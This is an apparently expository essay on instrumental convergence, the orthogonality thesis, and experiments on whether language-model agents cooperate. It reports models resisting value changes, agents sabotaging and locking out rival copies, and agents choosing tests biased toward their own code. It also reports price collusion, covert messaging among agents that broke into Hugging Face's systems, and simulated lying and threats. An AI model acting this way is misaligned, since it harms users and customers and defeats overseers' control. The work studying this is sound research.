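Agents with unrelated final goals may still want many of the same things along the way. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, unless their designers counteract them. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*. Other tendencies usually listed are staying in existence, gathering resources and keeping one's present goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any after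 someone switches it off, and it can make more if it has more energy. It will also resist a change that would make it produce thumbtacks instead, because it judges that change by how many paperclips would result.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave this argument a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. An agent can be dangerous in this way without disliking anyone. If it is indifferent to a forest and can use the wood, it will cut the forest down unless somebody makes that take more resources than the wood is worth.

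Agents with different goals can want the same things and still be in conflict. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker share a power supply of 100 units a day, and each unit makes one item. Their plans are nearly identical, since both try to get as many units as possible, but their interests are completely opposed because every unit that one gets is lost to the other.

Now suppose the power comes from a grid that fails unless both help to maintain it. Both get nothing if it fails, and if it runs, they disagree only about who gets 60 units and who gets 40. Across these three outcomes, the correlation between their payoffs is about 0.79. If the winner got all 100 units, the correlation would be −0.5. How much their interests overlap depends on how much they could lose together compared with how much one could take from the other.

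Two agents that each want to survive have different goals, because each wants its own survival. Convergence of goals removes conflict only if agents come to rank states of the world in the same order.

### Would reasoning lead to the same morality?

Some philosophers think that very intelligent agents could reach that kind of agreement by reflecting on ethics. These philosophers must assume that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, that greater intelligence helps an agent find them, and that an agent that finds them will act on them.

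The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A historian can be an expert on a religion without believing in it, and an AI could likewise master ethics and use that knowledge only to predict and persuade people.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that a *superintelligence* would by definition far exceed humans in virtually every domain, which should include reasoning about goals. Häggström (2021) considers their challenge in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Defenders of orthogonality seem to have to say that such an agent cannot reflect on its final goals, chooses never to, or reflects on them but never revises them. Häggström rules out the first option because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

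The best reply is that an agent needs a standard to judge a new goal by, and its present goal is the one it has. If an agent whose goal is to make paperclips reflects on whether to keep that goal, it will decide to keep it because doing so leads to more paperclips.

This reply works best for an agent with one clear goal. An agent with vague or conflicting goals, as most people have, might change them a lot after thinking about them. New knowledge can also make a goal impossible to pursue. An AI that wanted to send as many souls as possible to heaven would need another goal if it concluded that heaven does not exist. But these changes start from what each agent already wants, so two agents could reflect carefully and still end up with very different goals.

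*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis for a different reason. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence can work with any goal, but it doesn't show that the values will be shared. For example, a wolf and a deer have both learned what matters for their own survival, and their interests conflict because the wolf needs to eat the deer.

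### Changing one's own goals to win trust

Changing its goals can sometimes help an agent achieve the goals it already has. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argue that an AI would change its goals if doing so made other agents treat it better.

Suppose an AI can make 40 paperclips alone, or 100 with help from Alice, who wants 30 of them in return. Once Alice has helped, the AI does best by keeping all 100. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that breaking a promise is worse for it than losing 30 paperclips, Alice helps and the AI ends up with 70.

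The argument holds only if the AI needs something from others and they can observe at least part of its goals. An AI that could overpower everyone would have no such reason to change its goals. Miller and colleagues therefore accept a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *some* environment, but reject the strong form, that this is true in *every* environment. Their reason is that an AI among powerful peers would adjust its goals, and a smarter one would better see how.

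Visible goodwill can also backfire. If only one player in a prisoner's dilemma comes to care enough about the other to cooperate unconditionally, the other can exploit this by defecting. Each agent therefore needs to make the change in its goals depend on the other making the same change, as with the conditional promises in the last section.

Intense competition could bring goals much closer together. Suppose agents meet in random pairs every day, earn more the more visibly they care about their partners, and earn barely enough to survive. Each gains by caring slightly more than its rivals do, so the weight on its original goal shrinks towards zero. Miller and colleagues think such agents might end up with almost the same goals, though they stress that this is only a possibility.

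The same reasoning can produce goals that make conflict worse. For example, two agents might each make themselves unwilling to accept less than 80 per cent of a prize, and then clash, as in the game of Chicken. A series of changes can also leave an agent with the opposite of its original goal, even though it approved each one. A paperclip maker might agree to care equally about thumbtacks in order to win an ally. If a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war, the paperclip maker may agree to hate paperclips too, because by its new standard the extra thumbtacks are worth it.

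A stronger objection is that an AI gains more by pretending to change. It might even change sincerely but leave behind a hidden mechanism that later restores its old goals. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake, but humans may not be able to check it. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a dominant AI could still have a reason to treat people well, since it may expect to meet powerful agents from elsewhere who will judge it by how it treated life on Earth.

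### What competition selects for

Goals can also converge without any agent choosing to change them, if competition removes agents whose goals put them at a disadvantage. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human kindness arose this way. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who did not, affection helped hold those groups together, and anger made people punish cheats. Competing AI systems might develop similar values for similar reasons.

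According to Millidge, this requires agents that are roughly equal in power, gain from dealing with each other, communicate well and remember how others behaved. They must also have limited computing power. A rule against stealing saves people from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An agent that can do the calculation every time doesn't need the rule. Greater capability could therefore leave cooperation in place while removing the values that now support it.

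Those values might be easy to lose in any case. One commenter on the talk distinguishes caring about friendship for its own sake from cooperating out of a useful habit, and points out that even an old habit can change quickly. People who have walked the same way for decades walk differently as soon as they put on high heels.

Competition doesn't always make agents alike, either. Millidge notes that plankton compete fiercely and remain very diverse, because once one type becomes common, others benefit from evolving ways to counter it. Suppose pairs of agents contest a prize worth 10 points. An aggressive agent takes the whole prize from a passive one, two passive agents split it equally, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 5 points each. The rarer type does better, and the two do equally well when half the agents are aggressive, so selection preserves both.

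The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI agents, because companies and armed forces will copy the agents that perform best. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law". Small differences can add up quickly because AI systems may go through many generations in a short time. If equal numbers of agents care and don't care about humans at the start, and caring makes an agent 1 per cent less likely to be copied in each generation, those that don't care will outnumber those that do by about 150 to 1 after 500 generations.

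This argument assumes that caring about humans is a disadvantage and that competition is strong enough to override what developers intend. The obvious reply is that people can choose to copy the agents that treat them well. (A later section considers AI variants that depend on humans.)

Millidge and Hendrycks disagree less than they seem to. Millidge mostly describes how agents of similar strength treat each other, while Hendrycks argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards *other* species. Both could be right in a world where AI systems cooperate closely with one another and neglect humans.

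Peter McCluskey makes this distinction in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks more intelligent agents tend to behave more ethically. McCluskey puts the chance that cooperative agents will dominate the future at over 90 per cent, but is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans. People's treatment of chickens is a discouraging comparison. Most people seem to know the ethical objections to factory farming, but they respond mainly to what it would cost to change. McCluskey has the impression that greater wealth, but not greater intelligence, has made people treat animals slightly better.

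### Do more capable language models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas on language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They found that larger models' preferences were more coherent and more similar to one another.

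One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The rate was below 1 per cent in the largest models.

Coherence and convergence are separate findings, since two models that ranked all 500 outcomes in opposite orders would both be perfectly coherent. Models can also give similar answers but have conflicting goals when the outcomes concern "you". If two models both rank receiving the same parrot highly, only one can receive it.

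Some of the preferences were worrying. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as instrumental convergence predicts, though they were less favourable to gaining power by coercion. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Later evidence on coherence is more mixed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose an outcome at least as often each time the outcome becomes more desirable. On average, 59.5 per cent of the sequences met this standard.

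Larger models didn't reliably do better. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met the standard 59 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points. The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence. Most sequences rose overall.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off between earning points and avoiding something unwelcome, such as being shut down. The models' choices changed reliably with the intensity of the scenario in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

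A model's inconsistent choices may also be more structured than random errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers showed that no single ranking with random errors could explain such patterns, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

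If a model has several rankings, comparing averages could make two models look more or less alike than they are. However, the same kind of inconsistency appeared when models compared the populations of cities, where there is a right answer, so it may have causes other than conflicting values.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. When choosing which questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A). This trend weakened when the researchers excluded six models that strongly favoured the option in a particular position. For work tasks, no clear trend remained after a similar exclusion.

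### Are the models' preferences becoming more alike?

How much models agree depends on what researchers ask them to do. Wang and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of question types, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for their rankings of industries to work in. The more capable models tended to agree more with each other than with weaker ones. When the models could write about anything, 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative. But they did different things when given tools and free time. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 made mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

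In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas in which each possible action expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence. They recorded how often each model chose each value, and these profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between models. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

But each person answered only about a hundred questions, far fewer than most of the models did, so chance affected the human profiles more. Profiles can also match when individual decisions don't. Suppose two models each choose honesty over kindness in 60 per cent of cases. Their profiles are identical, but if their choices are unrelated, they agree in only 52 per cent of cases. This may partly explain why a 2025 study by Sachdeva, cited in *Institutional AI*, found low agreement between models on moral dilemmas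 from Reddit, although each model was fairly consistent with itself.

Huang and colleagues compared leading models with one another, so their result doesn't show whether agreement grows with capability. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models of different sizes on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models' choices were closer to people's, but making a model ten times larger reduced the distance by only about 21 per cent. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger.

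### Why models trained on similar data are weak evidence

Even strong convergence among these models would be weak evidence about intelligent agents in general, because the models are not independent cases. They learned from overlapping collections of human text, and developers then trained most of them to be helpful assistants.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' preferences are more alike because the models share training data. A larger model may reproduce the common patterns in that data more accurately. If so, models trained on different data need not become more alike as they grow more capable. Wang and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the original training text from those of later training, because they had no access to the models from before the later training.

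Researchers can also change a model's preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested avoided financial risk, though to different degrees. They also showed that further training could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. Mazeika and colleagues similarly moved a model's political preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. These results fit the orthogonality thesis, at least for the few preferences involved, because the training aimed to change the models' preferences rather than their capability.

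A better test of convergence would be to train models of increasing capability on different data and towards different goals. If their preferences still became more alike as they grew more capable, shared training could not be the explanation.

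## What experiments with AI systems show

The preference tests in the last section mostly asked one model at a time what it favoured. Researchers have also put language models into games and shared workplaces, where one agent's choices change another's results. Developers have since replaced most of these models, some several times, so the results are better evidence about what makes AI agents more or less cooperative than about how cooperative the newest systems are.

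### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

A *reasoning model* works through intermediate steps before it answers. In two studies from 2025, most reasoning models gave less to others than models that answered directly did.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) describes experiments with a *public goods game*, in which four players each decide whether to put their points into a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally among the players. A player who puts in 100 points gets only 50 back, but if all four put in 100, each ends up with 200. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado had it work through 15 steps before deciding, it contributed in 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

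They then compared models from four developers with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of a single-round game.

| Models (without, with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same model with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

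A selfish player does best by defecting in both games, so a model that pursues its own points will defect once it has worked this out. But Claude kept cooperating with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even with it off. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by sharing in what those partners contributed. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less and the o1 agents somewhat more, and in groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50 per cent.

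In the Warwick experiments, by contrast, people with higher reasoning scores cooperated more in repeated games. Those people knew how likely another round was, whereas Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had less reason to expect to gain from cooperating.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the members. An agent that had joined could then spend one token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The prompts set no goal, and agents could not build reputations because the researchers reshuffled their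 names every round.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All five reasoning models, from the o1 and o3 series, contributed less than any other model.

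However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, so more reasoning doesn't always make agents less cooperative. But it earned less at the highest setting, about 37 tokens a round, compared with 44 at the lowest and the 40 that agents would get if everyone contributed nothing. Agents at the highest setting handed out almost as many punishments as rewards, while the Llama agents hardly punished at all.

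The models in the table also differ in size and training, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than Li and Shirado's test, which varied the number of reasoning steps GPT-4o took. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have replaced them.

### When helping costs nothing

When an agent defects in a social dilemma, it may be unclear whether it is selfish or just playing the game well. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this ambiguity with an experiment in which agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed which agent held each piece, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the revenue of the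 whole system and to cooperate.

The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this finished 204 tasks. The first column of results below shows how close each model came.

To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every useful request and the agents only had to answer and submit, so a low score suggests that they were holding information back. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit, so a low score suggests incompetence.

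| Model | Share of optimum | With requests automated | With answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

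OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It could ask and submit almost perfectly when answers came automatically, but did badly when it had to answer other agents. The researchers searched the private notes that agents wrote each round. In 39 per cent of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". They found no such notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The agents had no reason to bargain, since each could give away everything it had at no loss.

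The conclusion about o3-mini is less convincing. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling because its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the system sent the requests automatically. But it had answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary version, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes were about withholding. With automatic requests, it also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it had every piece, compared with 95 per cent before. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would still have submitted those tasks. O3-mini may have received more automatic requests than it could handle.

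Small changes to the set-up helped a lot. Giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared raised o3 from 34 completed tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy raised GPT-5-mini from 79 to 157. Hiding both the other agents' earnings and each agent's earlier private notes helped most models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 15 per cent.

Across the eight models, a general measure of capability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16). With so few models, a real relationship in either direction could easily go unnoticed. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

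### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that arose from the agents' instructions. Researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different new programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

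Conflict broke out consistently with every model. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. In other runs, all but one gave up. A run counted as a truce only if all three agreed on a way to stop.

The models differed much more in how the conflict ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, most runs settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Agents that made peace often apologised, undid what they had done to one another and asked a human to decide.

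Newer models therefore did better at ending conflicts, but not at avoiding them. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before settling, and that models that are better at carrying out plans can use force sooner. As with the villages at the lake, different abilities had different effects. Foresight about how the others would react helped these agents stop, while technical skill made their first attacks more effective.

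A truce between agents can also be bad for the people they work for. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. When it won, the losing agents gave up the work their own users had given them.

The same report describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold identical goods. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. This is cooperation in the sense used so far, since all the sellers gained, but they gained at their customers' expense.

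Capability helped more clearly when agents had the same goal. In another test, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, taken together, favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

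All these agents were Claude models tested by their developer, which has since released newer models. Researchers would need to mix models from several developers to find out whether the truces depended on each agent facing copies of itself.

### Agents that can run out of resources

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models each had a store of energy and used some of it with every word they generated. They earned energy by answering exam questions. A model that ran out stopped working until another model donated some.

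When the researchers told each agent to maximise its own energy, none donated in the main version of the experiment. When they told agents to maximise the group's total, one agent spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, and three others spent between 3 and 13 per cent.

Almost all the donations went to the two largest models, which used the most energy. The donations kept these two models running longer, but the models earned back less than half of the energy they used. Donating also caused some agents to run out of energy themselves. The donations therefore probably lowered the group's total, though the agents meant to raise it.

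The selfish agents in this experiment had no stake in one another. None needed a partner to survive, and other active agents were mostly competitors, because agents who answered the same question correctly had to split the reward. The stake rule therefore predicts that they would refuse to donate, as they did. This result is only weak evidence about how selfish agents behave when their survival is linked.

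Selfish agents were not especially hostile either. In a version where an agent could make a question worthless to everyone by giving up little itself, only one agent did so, four times. The models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the researchers ran each version only five times.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, found agents that failed to look after themselves. The study used 540 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. In groups of four, they drew supplies from a shared stock for eight periods. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 and used up 20 per period, and the researchers removed any agent whose reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, an agent had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 per period.

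Many agents took too little, and by the end 22 per cent of the Claude agents, 25 per cent of the Llama agents and 32 per cent of the Nova agents had run out. The Claude agents took 13.4 on average, just below what they needed.

This restraint helped nobody because, as Downes and colleagues admit, the program granted every request in full and refilled the stock even if it hit zero. No agent could affect another, so the experiment doesn't test cooperation. It may not show self-sacrifice either. According to the rules, everyone would be removed if the stock collapsed, so an agent that held back may have been trying to protect itself as well as the group. The Nova agents started taking more as their reserves fell, but too late.

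### Unfamiliar partners

Most of these experiments matched a model with copies of itself. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that instead tested agents with partners they had never met. The contest used Concordia, a program that runs social situations in text. In one situation, merchants haggle over fruit. In another, workers decide whether to strike, and each is tempted to keep earning while the others hold out for higher wages. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which the organisers tested in 14 new scenarios.

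The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent that tried to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Every team in the contest had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it. The results therefore show that one small and now very old model cooperated poorly with strangers, but not whether a more capable model would do better. Several teams reported much higher scores in practice scenarios than in the final ones, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice partners. The grid-world agents from an earlier section also misjudged when cooperation was worthwhile.

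### Agents that gave up their own success

In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were each supposed to be working alone on a cybersecurity test. They found a way to leave messages for one another and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reports what two METR staff members and a contractor learned about the incident during six days at OpenAI.

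*Sacrifice Rational* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found agents mostly shared what they had discovered "with no clear benefit for their own task". The investigators looked for free riding and found none. One agent still had resources left for its own task when another asked it to try something that would end its run. Hundreds of other agents would learn from the result, but the agent itself would never see it. It agreed after hesitating for two hours.

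Goodwill is the obvious explanation for these agents' behaviour, but i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) gives three other possibilities from Or Rubin, who studies solidarity at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep pressing it, as they did here. Models also learn from many human stories of self-sacrifice. Finally, some developers may train agents in teams and reward them for the team's success.

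Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds evidence that training explains this behavior. OpenAI believes that training its agents to assist a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, the agent that gave up its run may have been following orders more than trying to help the other agents.

The agents may also have been giving up less than it seems, because an agent that cannot finish its task loses nothing by ending early. Henry reports that some of the tasks were impossible and that the organisers among the agents looked for volunteers who had little left to spend.

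*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence that some models act as if they had goodwill towards other models. The study tested five recent models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most considerate. For example, it supported an assistant model that expressed distress. It did more for others when it had to give up less to help them. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated models from their own family better than other models. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured behaviour that looks like concern for another's welfare, whatever its cause.

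### Instructions, training text and familiar games

Instructions explain some of the variation in these results. In *The Energy Society*, changing the goal in the prompt was enough to make agents that had never donated give until they ran out. An experiment that tells agents to maximise their own points shows how well they follow that instruction, but gives little evidence of what they would do without it. Instructions can't explain, however, why o3 withheld free information from a group whose revenue it was supposed to maximise. It responded much more strongly to a small payment than to a clearer instruction.

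Downes and colleagues favour an explanation based on training text. A model learns to predict human writing, which usually praises cooperation, and may then act out the cooperative part in whatever situation the prompt describes. They cite a 2026 study of Llama-3-8B in which the tendency to cooperate was stronger before the developer trained the model to follow instructions than afterwards. This suggests the tendency came from the training text, at least for that model in that game.

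On their account, reasoning moves a model away from this script and towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, so it should reduce cooperation where defecting has the higher payoff and increase it where cooperating does. Most of Li and Shirado's results fit the first prediction, though Claude's do not. To support the second, Downes and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models responded better to incentives than other models did when a good reputation was valuable.

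A model may also recognise a game from its training text. Many textbooks explain that a rational player defects in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and a reasoning model has more opportunity to recall this. In their repeated game, Li and Shirado tried to limit the problem by not telling the models that the game would repeat, since the models might have learned from training text that cooperation is a good strategy in repeated games. This precaution does not address the problem in single-round games, where the difference between models was largest.

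Recognition of familiar games can't be the whole explanation, because some of the least cooperative behaviour occurred in unfamiliar settings. Bargaining over information that everyone can share freely, or fighting a colleague over a programming language, isn't a textbook strategy. Still, o3 seems to have treated the sharing task as a market, so it may have applied a familiar game where it doesn't belong.

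### Training against a world that does not respond

Trivedi and colleagues blame AI systems' failures to cooperate on the way developers train and test them. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, they argue that standard methods assume that the world doesn't react to what the system does, that the world will stay as it was during training, and that other agents are just part of the environment. But people, institutions and other AI systems adapt as a model improves, unlike a fixed set of test questions.

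The standard mathematical model of learning by trial and error has the same limitation. In it, each possible outcome of an action has a fixed probability, whatever strategy the system uses. Once other agents start responding to the strategy, those probabilities change.

Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a city in which AI systems book restaurant tables. An assistant might learn that it is more likely to get its user a table if it books three and cancels two. If every assistant does this, restaurants will start to overbook, and the old data about which bookings succeed will no longer apply. Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy *self-undermining*. The more effectively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour. They therefore expect greater capability to make the problem worse.

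Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons why predicting how others will adapt would not be enough, even for a very capable system. The first is that there is no past data on situations the system itself creates, people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it, and there are too many agents to model. These limits seem weaker for a system that can reason about incentives, since someone who understands why restaurants overbook can predict it without having seen it happen. The second is that even if a system predicted everyone correctly, the people affected would have had no say in the outcome and might refuse to accept it.

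They also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperative AI without special effort. Competition rewards cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish cheats. But AI agents are often anonymous, and a developer can retrain one or release it under another name. When AI sellers meet repeatedly, they may learn to keep prices high, as the Claude agents did.

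Trivedi and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid the problems of interaction by building only one AI system, because even a single system has to act among people, companies and other algorithms. This is their reply to the possible objection that one well-designed system is easier to oversee than many interacting ones.

The experiments in this section partly support their argument. Agents that assume the world is passive would be slow to recognize that an obstacle is another agent with its own instructions, and the conflicts between Claude agents began this way. But Mythos 5 almost always recognized the other agent within four hours. A direct test would compare equally capable systems trained with and without partners that adapt, but nobody has done this.

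Practice with other agents is also not enough to make a system cooperative, because what agents learn from one another depends on what their developers reward. Anderson recounts that Anthropic trained some Claude models to resist hostile agents and to run businesses. In a simulated market, these models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

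### What small games can predict

Many researchers doubt that simple games are good evidence of behaviour elsewhere. Downes and colleagues make the most fundamental objection, which is that a language model in a game has nothing at stake. Cooperation is a problem for people because they could gain by acting against the group. In their view, a model can describe such a conflict of interest accurately but is not a party to it, because losing 20 points does not change the model in any way.

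This is a strong argument against using language models as stand-ins for people, which is its main purpose. It is weaker about how AI agents themselves will behave. A company's purchasing agent will also get its goals from a prompt and will lose nothing itself if it gets a bad price. If it bargains hard because of its prompt, knowing that it has nothing at stake does not help the supplier.

A second objection is that the samples are much smaller than they look. When 30 copies of a Claude model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their work the same name. A hundred trials with one model are therefore more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, all the copies settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. A mixed population of agents might behave very differently.

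Small changes in wording or set-up can also change the result. Hiding other agents' earnings and each agent's old notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, even though the payoffs were the same. Trivedi and colleagues point out that most tests use scripted partners, which don't learn as real partners do.

The OpenAI incident is a useful check on how well the earlier games predict behavior in real systems. In those games, OpenAI's reasoning models mostly kept their points, and o3 treated free information as a bargaining chip. About a year later, OpenAI agents in a real system shared almost everything they found. A forecast based on the games would have wrongly predicted that these agents would mostly withhold information. The games may still have described the earlier models correctly, since the later agents were different models with different training.

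Games are more reliable for comparing versions of the same situation. When Yadav and colleagues changed one payment, o3 nearly tripled its output, and donations began when Hansen and colleagues changed one sentence. These comparisons can show what an agent responds to, even if the amount of cooperation in any one version would not carry over to another model or task.

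## Whether mutual need can keep humans and advanced AI at peace

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from this sentence. Butler's comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because people's dependence on cattle leads them to feed the animals and protect them from wolves, but also to kill them for food.

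Economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies have offered more recent versions of this hope. Smith and Brynjolfsson, discussed earlier, expect people to stay useful enough to earn good wages or keep bargaining power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Some legal scholars would give AI systems the right to trade, so that both sides keep gaining from peace. On all these views, the relationship could stay good for humans even if the AI did not care about them.

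### What an AI gains by keeping humans

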